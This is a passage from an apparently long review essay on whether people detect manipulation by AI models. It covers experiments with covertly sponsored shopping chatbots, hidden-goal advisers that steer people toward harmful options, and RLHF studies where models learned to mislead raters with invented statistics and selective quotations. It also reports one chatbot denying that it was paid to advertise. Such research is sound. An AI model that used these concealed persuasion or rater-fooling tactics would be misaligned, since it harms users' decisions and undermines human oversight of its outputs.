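Participants readily spotted replies that broke a strong social norm or were obviously selling something, but they often mistook flattery for politeness and padding for thoroughness. Some who missed the padding said that because the reply had answered the question, they had paid little attention to how it did so. In another scenario, the assistant congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. One participant found this heart-warming and felt deceived only after considering the more cautious reply.

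In 57 of the 310 cases that Shi and colleagues count as recognised, the participant still preferred the manipulative reply, for example because the praise was pleasant. The total of 310 does not fit their reported average of about 7.5 patterns recognised out of 11, which implies roughly 255 cases. The higher count may include cases where participants recognised a pattern only after the interviewer had explained it.

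Participants disagreed about who was responsible. For the fake counsellor, 22 blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. For a reply that invented academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. In the flattery scenario, six blamed the user, and one of them said that users "just blindly trust" the model. These attributions may affect what people notice later, because someone who blames a misleading reply on a technical fault has little reason to suspect a hidden aim in the next one.

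### Prompted and unprompted noticing

Brand favouritism allows a rough comparison between readers who are looking for manipulation and readers who are not. When Shi and colleagues asked participants about it directly, 91% recognised it, whereas only 22.3% of Salvi and colleagues' shoppers reported bias after an assistant had argued for sponsored books. The direct question probably does not explain the whole difference. Shi and colleagues' participants saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, which showed them what an answer without product listings looked like. Nobody in their scenario had asked for product recommendations, while the shoppers expected an assistant to recommend books. Shi and colleagues' participants were also judging someone else's conversation and did not need the answer for anything.

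The participants also had practice, because the interviewer asked about manipulation 11 times and, before moving on, explained each pattern a participant had missed. One participant who had missed the flattery said she would not have realised it was manipulation if nobody had pointed it out.

Prompting readers probably raises false alarms too, but Shi and colleagues' recognition rates cover only the manipulative replies. Of the 34 participants, 17 recognised the flattering reply, the same number expected if everyone had picked one of the two replies at random. Participants could also answer "neither" and had to explain their choice, so they were not simply guessing, but the result is weak evidence that people can detect flattery.

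Studies that ask readers to look for slant are most informative when readers do badly. If half of readers miss a tactic when asked to look for it, most people who just want an answer will probably miss it too. A high score is much weaker evidence about ordinary use. To measure the effect of prompting itself, a study would need to show two groups the same answers and ask only one group to look for bias.

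### How far people agree about manipulation

Saying that a reader missed a manipulative reply assumes that it was manipulative. Researchers who build collections of manipulative dialogues check such judgements by having several people label the same dialogue. They rarely rely on the percentage of matching labels, because people can often agree by chance. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, label 100 dialogues:

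| | Ben: manipulative | Ben: not manipulative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: manipulative | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ana: not manipulative | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 dialogues. But each of them calls 80% of the dialogues not manipulative, so if they had applied their labels at random, they would still have agreed 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

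κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

By a common rule of thumb, agreement is substantial when kappa is above 0.60 and almost perfect above 0.80. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators.

In published studies, annotators' agreement about manipulation is mostly moderate. Three annotators judged each dialogue in *MentalManip* (2024), with a kappa of 0.596. Agreement was 0.52 for the dataset in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025). The five students who labelled dialogues for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reached 0.429, and found accusation, denial and feigned innocence especially hard to judge. For the courtroom exchanges in *CLAIM* (2025), agreement was 0.68 on whether an exchange was manipulative and 0.59 on who was manipulating. All of these figures except the students' are higher than the 0.35 to 0.49 that Smith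 and colleagues reached on chatbot replies.

Annotators still disagree when they score manipulation by degree. In *CogManip* (2026), which covers 1,680 dialogues with AI, some annotators gave scores ranging from 0 to 120, and even members of the same group used the scale differently. After the researchers adjusted for these habits, human scores had a correlation of 0.459 with those of an AI judge. Either set of scores therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, although the researchers call the correlation strong evidence of consistency.

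In Ana and Ben's table, each annotator missed half of the dialogues that the other labeled manipulative. A study that used either annotator's labels as the answer key could report a 50% hit rate among ordinary readers as a failure, although the other annotator did no better. Taking a majority vote among several annotators makes the key more reliable, but the outvoted annotators may be just as sure of their view. In a quarter of the dialogues in *Boosting Large Language Models*, the losing label had at least 36% of the annotators' combined confidence.

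Experiments that instruct a model to slant its answers do not need annotators to identify the slanted ones. Shi and colleagues, however, decided for themselves which replies counted as manipulative. A participant who saw nothing manipulative in a summary of a paywalled article may have understood what the assistant had done but disagreed with the researchers about whether it was manipulative.

Some disagreement may come from missing information. In *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), two people who had all the supporting evidence labelled 100 conversation samples and reached a kappa of 0.782. They gave the same label 83% of the time, barely more often than Ana and Ben, but chance agreement works out to only about 22% from those figures. The result fits the idea that people judge omissions more consistently when they know what a speaker left out, though a proper test would have the same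 annotators also judge the samples without the evidence.

### Whether people think AI influences them

Surveys also ask people how much they think media or AI influences them. *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses* explains that the sociologist W. Phillips Davison coined the term "third-person effect" for people's tendency to overestimate how much mass communication sways others. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I see a double-edged sword*, found a related pattern among 1,004 Americans, who tended to believe they used ChatGPT more critically than other people did. The size of this gap depended on how much respondents thought they knew about ChatGPT, not on how much they actually knew.

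People may still think they are harder to influence than others after encountering a persuader. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, participants thought that social media bots posing as humans influenced other people more than they influenced the participants themselves. After encountering such bots, participants raised their estimates of the influence on both groups, and the gap grew slightly.

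However, people do not always consider themselves immune. *We Are Equally Vulnerable* (Fu and Li, 2026) surveyed 726 people, who recognised that AI-generated misinformation easily influences them too. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of Americans in which 22% of chatbot users said they had felt manipulated, and 55% of adults were not confident that other people would keep their ability to think critically. These two questions are too different to show whether respondents thought others were more vulnerable than themselves.

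Even if people clearly rate themselves as more critical than the average person, this does not show that they underestimate AI's influence on them. A representative sample cannot be more critical than average, so some of its members must be wrong. But they may be right about themselves and too pessimistic about everyone else. Researchers would need to measure actual influence to tell whether people are misjudging themselves or others.

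In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 Americans to imagine buying products for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading its description, then again after reading each of two sources: an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves. Half saw the summary first, and half saw the reviews first. The summaries shifted ratings, especially when they came first. Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes changed their ratings more. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may underestimate the summaries' influence. But helpfulness is not the same as influence. A bad summary could put a shopper off a camera even if they found the reviews more useful. Asking participants how much each source had changed their rating would have tested their awareness of influence more directly.

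## Experiments with advisers and shopping assistants that have a hidden goal

Experiments on shopping and practical advice avoid some of the disputes about what counts as a balanced political answer. If researchers tell an assistant to promote a particular book, they know which book it is promoting and can count how many people chose it. Some researchers also include an option that is clearly better for the participant, so they can tell whether the advice did harm.

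### A bookshop with sponsored titles

Salvi and colleagues ran the most detailed of the shopping experiments in January and February 2026. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, priced from about $3 to $10. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Only after the experiment ended did the researchers find they could not deliver e-books, so they paid people the price instead.

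Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. People choosing without influence would have picked one about 20% of the time. One group used an ordinary search page. The other four groups described what they wanted to a chatbot, which showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. The five models were about equally persuasive.

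| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Correct picks among those reporting bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Listed them first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement only | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, open persuasion | Argued for them | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
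| Chatbot, labelled persuasion | Argued for them, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | Argued for them while trying to avoid notice | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

"Open" here means only that the model had no instruction to be subtle. It still kept the sponsorship secret.

Putting sponsored books first made little difference to what people chose, whether on the search page or in the chat, so the conversational format had little effect by itself. When the chatbot was instructed to argue for them, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled.

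To see how the persuasion worked, Salvi and colleagues had three language models classify the chatbots' descriptions of the books. Under open persuasion, the chatbots strongly praised nearly every sponsored book, but how they described the other books better predicted what people chose. Shoppers were more likely to take a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. These are correlations, and the analysis could not show how much the praise mattered because almost every sponsored book received it. Underselling is harder for a shopper to see than enthusiasm, because recognizing it requires knowing the other four books.

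### What the detection score measures

Participants who answered yes when asked about bias then saw a list of all the books the system had shown them and ticked the ones it had seemed to favour. Their score was the share of ticked books that were sponsored. Those who reported no bias scored zero.

The average score therefore combines two steps, reporting bias and identifying the sponsored books. Most shoppers failed at the first, but the few who reported bias usually ticked sponsored books. Under open persuasion, 22.3% reported bias and 80.1% of the books they ticked were sponsored, which gives the overall score of 17.9%. Under concealment, 14.6% reported bias and 68.0% of the books they ticked were sponsored. The score is lenient in one respect, since a shopper who ticked one sponsored book and missed three others would still get 100%.

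The experiment has no clean false alarm rate, because every condition promoted something, but the ticks help estimate one. People on the search page who reported bias ticked sponsored books 24.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected from ticking at random, so they were mostly not reacting to the sponsorship. Perhaps about one person in ten would report bias even in an honest shop. If we use the 10.7% from the placement-only chatbot as a rough false alarm rate, d′ is about 0.5 for open persuasion and 0.2 for concealed persuasion, both very low.

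Results from the labelled condition suggest that the question also failed to identify some people who had noticed the promotion. The researchers had warned this group that the chatbot would promote certain products, and a label appeared beside each one, yet 60% said they had noticed no bias. Some may have ignored the warning and the labels. Others may have read them but not considered the promotion biased, because the shop had disclosed it. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants registered the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments.

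A similar gap could exist in the unlabelled conditions. A shopper may notice that an assistant is pushing a book but not call this bias, because recommending books is a shop assistant's job. The 22.3% could therefore understate how many people noticed the sales pitch. This explanation fits the low figure under concealment less well, because there was less of a pitch to notice.

### Labels, concealment and the debriefing

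The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the label and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a 15-point drop to a 4-point rise. Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the others, on newly recruited participants, so differences between the two samples could have contributed. The results rule out the possibility that the label protects nearly everyone, but it may still have had some effect.

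Concealment had a larger effect, and it reduced persuasion as well as detection. Compared with the placement-only chatbot, open persuasion increased the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points and the share who reported bias by 12. Concealed persuasion increased them by 14 and 4. Both increases were roughly 60% to 65% smaller, so the main difference seems to be that the concealed chatbot persuaded less, not that it hid its persuasion better. Another analysis supports this reading. After the researchers adjusted for how differently the chatbots described sponsored and unsponsored books, the gap in choices between the open and concealed versions shrank from 20.5 points to 1.7.

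A seller who wants to avoid suspicion therefore has to give up some sales, at least if the only tool is an instruction to the model. But the remaining influence was substantial. Under concealment, participants reported bias at a rate statistically indistinguishable from that for the placement-only chatbot, while the share choosing a sponsored book was 1.5 times as high. A company could also train a model on sales and complaints to find a better compromise, which this experiment did not attempt.

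Salvi and colleagues then tested whether people stood by their choices. Each participant could keep the book or exchange it for one dollar, before the debriefing and again after learning which books had been sponsored. Under open persuasion, the share keeping the book fell from 37.6% to 32.4%. Of the roughly 150 people who had initially kept theirs, 26 switched to the dollar. The share fell by about as much in the labelled and concealed conditions, but by only 1.2 points on the search page.

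The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. They may be right, but the test was not very demanding. The alternative was a dollar, so keeping the book showed only that people still valued it at more than a dollar, not that they preferred it to the books the chatbot had criticized. Nearly two-thirds had already taken the dollar and had no book to reconsider. Others learned at the debriefing that their own book had never been sponsored. Because the sponsorship was random, even people who had followed the chatbot's advice usually got a reasonable book and had little reason to regret it.

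### Seeing the brand but not the advert

An assistant can also advertise while helping with tasks other than shopping. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product mentions into its answers. They told 179 American participants that the study was about the chatbot's personality, and had them use it for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals and drafting a cover letter. About a third got answers without adverts, a third got unlabelled adverts, and a third got adverts with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

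Between 67% and 88% of participants who received adverts, depending on the group, noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer realised that these were adverts. One participant wrote, "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored", and explained that these were popular and trustworthy places to learn. Others mistook the advertisers' links for references, which made the answers seem better sourced. Participants rated GPT-4o with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than GPT-4o without adverts, but each group had about 30 people, so the difference may not be reliable.

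These participants had read the promotional material and remembered it, but they didn't recognise its purpose. According to the persuasion knowledge model, that leaves them with little defence. The same participants can also show high or low rates of noticing, depending on whether researchers ask them about brands or about advertising.

About half of the people whose chatbot answers included the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it. Only a handful clicked on it, while around 18 asked the chatbot about the products or told it to stop mentioning them. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, and the chatbot denied it. A user who checks by asking the assistant is relying on the same system that has the hidden goal.

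### An early experiment in which most people noticed

In Werner, Soraperra and colleagues' 2024 paper, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, 61% of participants detected the steering, although the title suggests otherwise. The researchers analysed data from 528 people in Britain, who spent up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. The assistant promoted one novel to half of the participants and the other to the rest. Participants then said which they would buy, but did not have to buy either.

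The assistant had a large effect. Werner and colleagues estimate that 36% of people would have chosen the other novel if the assistant had promoted it instead. The effect was somewhat weaker, but still clear, among people who detected the steering. As in Fisher and colleagues' study of political chatbots, noticing the steering did not reliably make people resist it, though in both studies the people who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways.

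Every assistant tried to influence people, so "yes" was always the correct answer to whether it had done so. Werner and colleagues also asked which novel the assistant had favoured, and the answers show roughly how many people were guessing. People who said yes without having noticed anything would name the right novel about half the time, but 96.3% of those who said yes named the right one. If the 3.7% who named the wrong novel were guessing, then about as many others guessed correctly, so only about 7% of the yes answers were guesses. On that estimate, roughly 57% of all participants had really noticed something.

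This is far above the 22.3% who reported bias in Salvi and colleagues' study, and several features of the design could explain the difference. Werner and colleagues told participants in advance that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books. They also offered a possible £2 bonus for answering the questions about steering correctly, which gave people a reason to search their memories. The imbalance was easy to see because participants compared only two novels. The assistant mentioned the favoured one about 15 times per conversation and the other about nine. Salvi and colleagues' shoppers had to spot one favoured book in every five, often in several different sets.

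### Advisers that recommend a worse option

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave their adviser a more harmful goal than steering a shopper from one good novel to another. They gave each of 233 participants three scenarios, either about purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one option that was clearly the best and three that were harmful in different ways. The harmful purchases included a product well over the stated budget and one with a low initial price but expensive subscription fees. The harmful responses to emotional problems included avoiding the problem and blaming oneself.

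Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. One version of the adviser tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering the person toward one of the harmful options. A third had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation strategies.

In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the second adviser and 59.6% with the third, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures, including 35.8% for the neutral adviser.) In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order. The manipulative advisers also kept people from finding the best option, which people moved to in about 5% of financial decisions, compared with 31.7% with the neutral adviser.

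In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the adviser's hidden goal did about as much damage in financial decisions as in emotional ones, raising the rate of harmful switches above the neutral adviser's by about 33 points and 30 points respectively. Sabour and colleagues infer that people are easier to manipulate about money than about emotions, perhaps because they trust a computer more on matters that involve numbers. Their control group casts doubt on this, because people made more harmful switches in the financial scenarios even when the adviser was trying to help.

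Most participants described the manipulative advisers as helpful. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% described the second adviser this way and 78.9% the third, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Sabour and colleagues treat this as a sign that people were largely unaware of the manipulation, but someone can find an adviser helpful and still suspect its motives.

Their figures on suspicion are better evidence. Nobody asked participants about ulterior motives, but some brought them up in their feedback:

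| Adviser | Suspicion in financial scenarios | Suspicion in emotional scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden goal | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and manipulation strategies | 28.9% | 9.7% |

This experiment, unlike the shopping ones, included an honest adviser for comparison. Almost nobody accused the honest adviser of anything, so the suspicion in the financial scenarios was largely a response to the manipulation. In the emotional scenarios, the differences between advisers were small enough to be due to chance. All of these figures probably understate how many people noticed the manipulation, because they are based on unprompted comments.

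The list of strategies roughly doubled the share of people who became suspicious about the financial advice, but it did not increase the share who switched to a harmful option. Each group had only about 40 people, so the doubling reflects a difference of about six people. If the result can be replicated, recognisable manipulation strategies can make an adviser easier to catch without making it more persuasive, and an adviser with a hidden goal does not need them to persuade people.

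### Manipulative text and changed minds

Two larger studies tested whether the amount of manipulation in a conversation predicts its effect. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) first sets out a two-part scheme, called PUPPET, for classifying influence. The first part is for deciding whether the influence is manipulation, based on how far the adviser hides its aim, whether it exploits emotional or cognitive weaknesses, and whether it tailors its approach to the individual. The second part is for deciding whether the influence is wrong, based on whom it benefits, how vulnerable the person is, and whether they can undo what the adviser steered them into. Under this scheme, an adviser that secretly nudges someone toward a healthier habit may be manipulating them for their own good.

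The experiment covered five kinds of hidden goal: making people dependent on the assistant, putting productivity ahead of wellbeing, extracting personal data, selling products and shaping what people believe about a subject. Each had a harmful and a benign version. The 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, chose an everyday question such as "Should I start investing?" and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. In some conversations the assistant had no hidden goal, and in some it had a profile of the participant. Smith and colleagues, who reused this design to test warnings, report that the harmful goals produced the largest changes in belief in the experiment described here.

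Across all the conversations, ratings changed by just under 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction, but the median change was close to zero. The two figures differ because some participants' ratings moved a lot and because ratings moved in opposite directions. Some of the movement was probably noise, since people rarely put a slider in the same place twice.

Shen and colleagues then scored every conversation with tools that other researchers had developed to detect manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine measures had almost no correlation with how far a participant's rating had moved (−0.05 to 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The ninth, an overall rating of how persuasive the assistant was, reached 0.14. Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the participant's final rating directly, with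 correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. But their input also included the starting rating, which helps with the prediction because someone who starts near zero has little room to move down.

The detectors may be bad at recognising manipulation, which human annotators also find hard. Noise in the ratings would weaken the correlations further. But Shen and colleagues' explanation is that the detectors measure manipulative language rather than belief change, and either can occur without the other. If so, a reader could be expert at recognising manipulative language and still be a poor judge of when an assistant had influenced them. The study's main analyses concern belief change and do not test what participants noticed.

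Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, reached a similar conclusion on a much larger scale. The Google DeepMind researchers tested their company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with a total of 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, it had only the goal, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A control group read information cards instead of talking to the model.

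The model changed both beliefs and behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues measured behaviour by asking participants to commit to an action in principle and then to commit money, so the outcome did not depend entirely on what people said they thought. Results differed between topics and countries, and the researchers warn against assuming that a finding from one place will hold in another. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was.

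The information cards were also one-sided, which makes the experiment a demanding test of the chatbot because it had to outperform another slanted source. The difference between the groups therefore measures what conversation adds to one-sided information, and excludes any effect of the one-sidedness itself. The survey afterwards covered general impressions of the model and trust in AI, so the study was better suited to measuring influence than to measuring whether participants noticed it.

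These two studies and Sabour and colleagues' experiment indicate that counting manipulative tactics is a poor way to judge how much influence an assistant has. Salvi and colleagues did find that the chatbots' treatment of the books predicted what people chose, but they measured it by comparing each sponsored book's description with those of its rivals, rather than by counting tactics. A cautious remark about a novel is not manipulative in itself, and a reader would see a problem only after noticing that the chatbot was consistently more cautious about the books nobody had paid to promote.

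### How the tasks differ

Four of the six experiments provide some evidence about noticing:

| Study | Decision | What participants stood to gain or lose | Length of conversation | Was one option clearly better? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | An e-book from a large catalogue | The book or $1 | One short session | No | 22.3% under open persuasion, 14.6% under concealment |
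| Tang and colleagues | Writing and planning tasks | Nothing | About 20 messages from the user | No | Most saw brands, fewer saw advertising |
| Werner and colleagues | One of two novels | Nothing | About 8 messages from the user | No | 61% |
| Sabour and colleagues | Purchases or emotional problems | Nothing | At least 10 turns | Yes | 8% to 29%, unprompted |

Participants noticed more often in studies where the researchers encouraged suspicion more strongly. Sabour and colleagues did not ask about hidden motives, Salvi and colleagues asked a plain question afterwards, and Werner and colleagues warned people beforehand and offered a bonus for the right answer. The tasks differ in too many other ways for this to be the whole explanation, but it is still a reason not to compare the percentages directly.

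The stakes were low in all of these experiments. Even Salvi and colleagues' shoppers, who expected a real book, mostly preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen. People choosing a pension or a medical treatment may read the advice more carefully and check it elsewhere, but they may also depend on it more because the subject is harder. This is difficult to test because ethical rules prevent researchers from letting an adviser talk people into losing their savings. Akbulut and colleagues used real money but kept the possible harm small for this reason.

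A longer conversation gives people more chances to spot a pattern. Tang and colleagues' chatbot mentioned its products about eight times per conversation, and one user complained that it had brought up the same company three times and asked whether it was a "spokesbot". A single mention would probably not have raised that suspicion. But a longer conversation also gives the assistant more time to build trust and learn what the person wants. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, participants were slightly more likely to make a harmful switch in later scenarios than in earlier ones, though the trend was not statistically significant. None of the researchers varied conversation length to see which effect is stronger.

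The researchers also mostly chose decisions on which people had weak preferences. Werner and colleagues picked two novels by the same author, with similar prices and ratings, so that few participants would have a favourite. Sabour and colleagues removed the brand names from their products. Weak preferences make an assistant's influence easier to measure, but they leave readers without one of their main defences, rejecting advice that conflicts with what they already want. The large effects in these experiments are therefore a better guide to unfamiliar purchases than to choices between products that people know well.

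Having a clearly better option should help people notice a bad recommendation, because they can compare it with what they asked for. Sabour and colleagues' participants had a list of all four options and the stated budget, so they could check, for example, whether a recommended product was too expensive. Even so, those who talked to the manipulative advisers switched to a harmful purchase about 60% of the time. People who ask an assistant for suggestions in ordinary life usually have no such list. The assistant decides which options appear, and if it leaves out the best one, the user can't compare the recommendation with it.

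## Tests of raters on answers known to be wrong

Researchers often cannot say who is right when readers disagree about whether an answer on gun control is slanted. Questions with a known correct answer avoid this problem, because a rater who approves a wrong answer has made a mistake. Researchers can then measure the share of wrong answers that raters approve, which is called the wrong-answer acceptance rate or, in some papers, the false positive rate.

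These mistakes also affect training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. They then train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters regularly approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training will tend to produce more of them.

Although wrong answers differ from slanted ones, many of the wrong answers in these tests came with an argument built from selected evidence. To reject such an answer, a rater has to notice what the argument left out. Readers must do the same to detect slant.

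### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested raters on two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text, usually a story, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a set problem. The same output can receive three different scores, or rewards:

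| Reward | Reading task | Programming task |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | The choice matches the answer that three to five people reached without a time limit | The program passes every official test (34 on average) |
| Human approval | A rater with three minutes judges the choice correct | A rater with ten minutes judges the program correct |
| Trained stand-in for approval | A reward model gives the answer a high score | The program passes the two simplest official tests |

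RLHF directly raises only the reward model's score. If raters tend to believe arguments that contain statistics, the reward model will give such arguments high scores, and training will make the assistant produce more statistics, real or invented. Human approval will also rise, without any gain in correctness, so developers who check progress by asking people to rate the new answers will conclude that the model has improved.

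A model can also exploit quirks of the stand-in that people do not share. Wen and colleagues cite an older summarising model whose barely readable text scored well on an automatic measure. People can immediately reject such text, so it does less harm than output that also fools them.

In programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they used the two simplest tests instead. They did this because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Raters' verdicts correlated with passing those two tests at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63), but with true correctness at only 0.49.

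### Raters before and after RLHF

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each had the full text on screen and three minutes per question. For programming, they hired 10 students who knew Python, gave them ten minutes per program and let them run tests. These raters were probably better than average, since the researchers had dropped 10 readers and 10 programmers after a trial phase, including readers who simply agreed with the model. Raters also earned more money for correct verdicts.

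The raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The researchers trained the reading model twice, with a different reward model each time. One reward model was trained on people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

| Setting | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | Mistaken verdicts on all answers, before and after | Rise in approval of all answers |
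|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three settings. A rater guessing at random would accept half of the wrong answers, so the raters did only slightly better than chance before RLHF and considerably worse than chance afterwards.

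The raters had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (lower sensitivity, or d′, in signal detection terms), as well as more lenient (a lower threshold for accepting an answer). If they had only become more lenient, they would also have approved more of the right answers, and each of those approvals would have reduced the number of mistaken verdicts. In programming, approval and mistaken verdicts rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 points), so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. By the same arithmetic, most of the extra approvals in the Chatbot Arena setting went to wrong answers, and in the other reading setting approval of right answers fell.

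The raters still made an effort with the answers produced after RLHF. Readers used their full three minutes with both sets of answers, and programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

Three minutes was too short to read the texts, however. They averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most adults need about 15 minutes to read. The raters had to search the text instead, with the model's argument as a guide to where to look.

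### What made the wrong answers convincing

The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments stuck to one answer and their fallacies were harder to spot. In one case the model invented research findings with precise dollar figures, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

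Other arguments used genuine quotations. In one story, robots called the Belphins govern Earth. The trained model argued that they were an alien race and quoted scattered lines that seemed to fit, and the rater wrote that the model had provided the evidence needed. The earlier version had also quoted lines for the same wrong answer, but the rater saw that they did not support it. Checking that each quotation is genuine does not reveal this kind of error, as with the true but misleading facts in Costello and colleagues' experiment.

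The wrong programs changed in a similar way after RLHF. They often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so raters relied more on testing. In one example, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the later one only 26.8%. The rater caught only the earlier one, because its mistake was in a short, separate function.

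### A challenge to the training results

Wen and colleagues present these changes as an unintended result of a standard RLHF procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the procedure was far from standard.

During RLHF, the code cut each text to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened texts, and it judged that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the text, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was correct. A model trained this way can rarely work out the correct answer and gains little when it does, so its best strategy is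 to pick an option and defend it well. In the reruns with the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with the full text available to both models. This required longer inputs, so they replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which they also had reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%.

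They also tested the new model and prompts without the restored text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the text. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests the original pattern depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers said they withheld the information deliberately, because human raters also work with limited information. That is a reasonable defence of withholding it from a reward model meant to imitate hurried raters, although the original paper does not mention the choice. It is a weaker defence of cutting the text for the model that has to answer, since a developer who wanted correct answers would not do that.

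Chandna and colleagues' challenge is incomplete because they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. Nobody has shown raters the 28% of answers that their improved model still got wrong, and those errors could be easier or harder to catch than the original ones. In the programming setting, they found that the code cut short about 35% of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. These faults are less severe than those in the reading task, and Chandna and colleagues did not test their effect.

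They also accept that training on approval can teach models to mislead people, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. The best-known example is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. But they object to using this experiment as evidence of how often ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

The raters had the full text, so none of the faults affects the measurements of what they accepted. Before RLHF, they approved more than 40% of the wrong reading answers and about 30% of the wrong programs. They approved wrong answers from the trained models more often, but much of that increase may be due to a training set-up that rewarded persuasion and gave the model little chance to be right. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found in the original paper that correctness improved and acceptance of wrong answers rose much less when they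 used true correctness as the reward.

Both sets of percentages come from raters working under time pressure and judging small models that are now several years old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these but write better arguments, so the figures are not a good estimate of what raters would accept today.

### Confident answers

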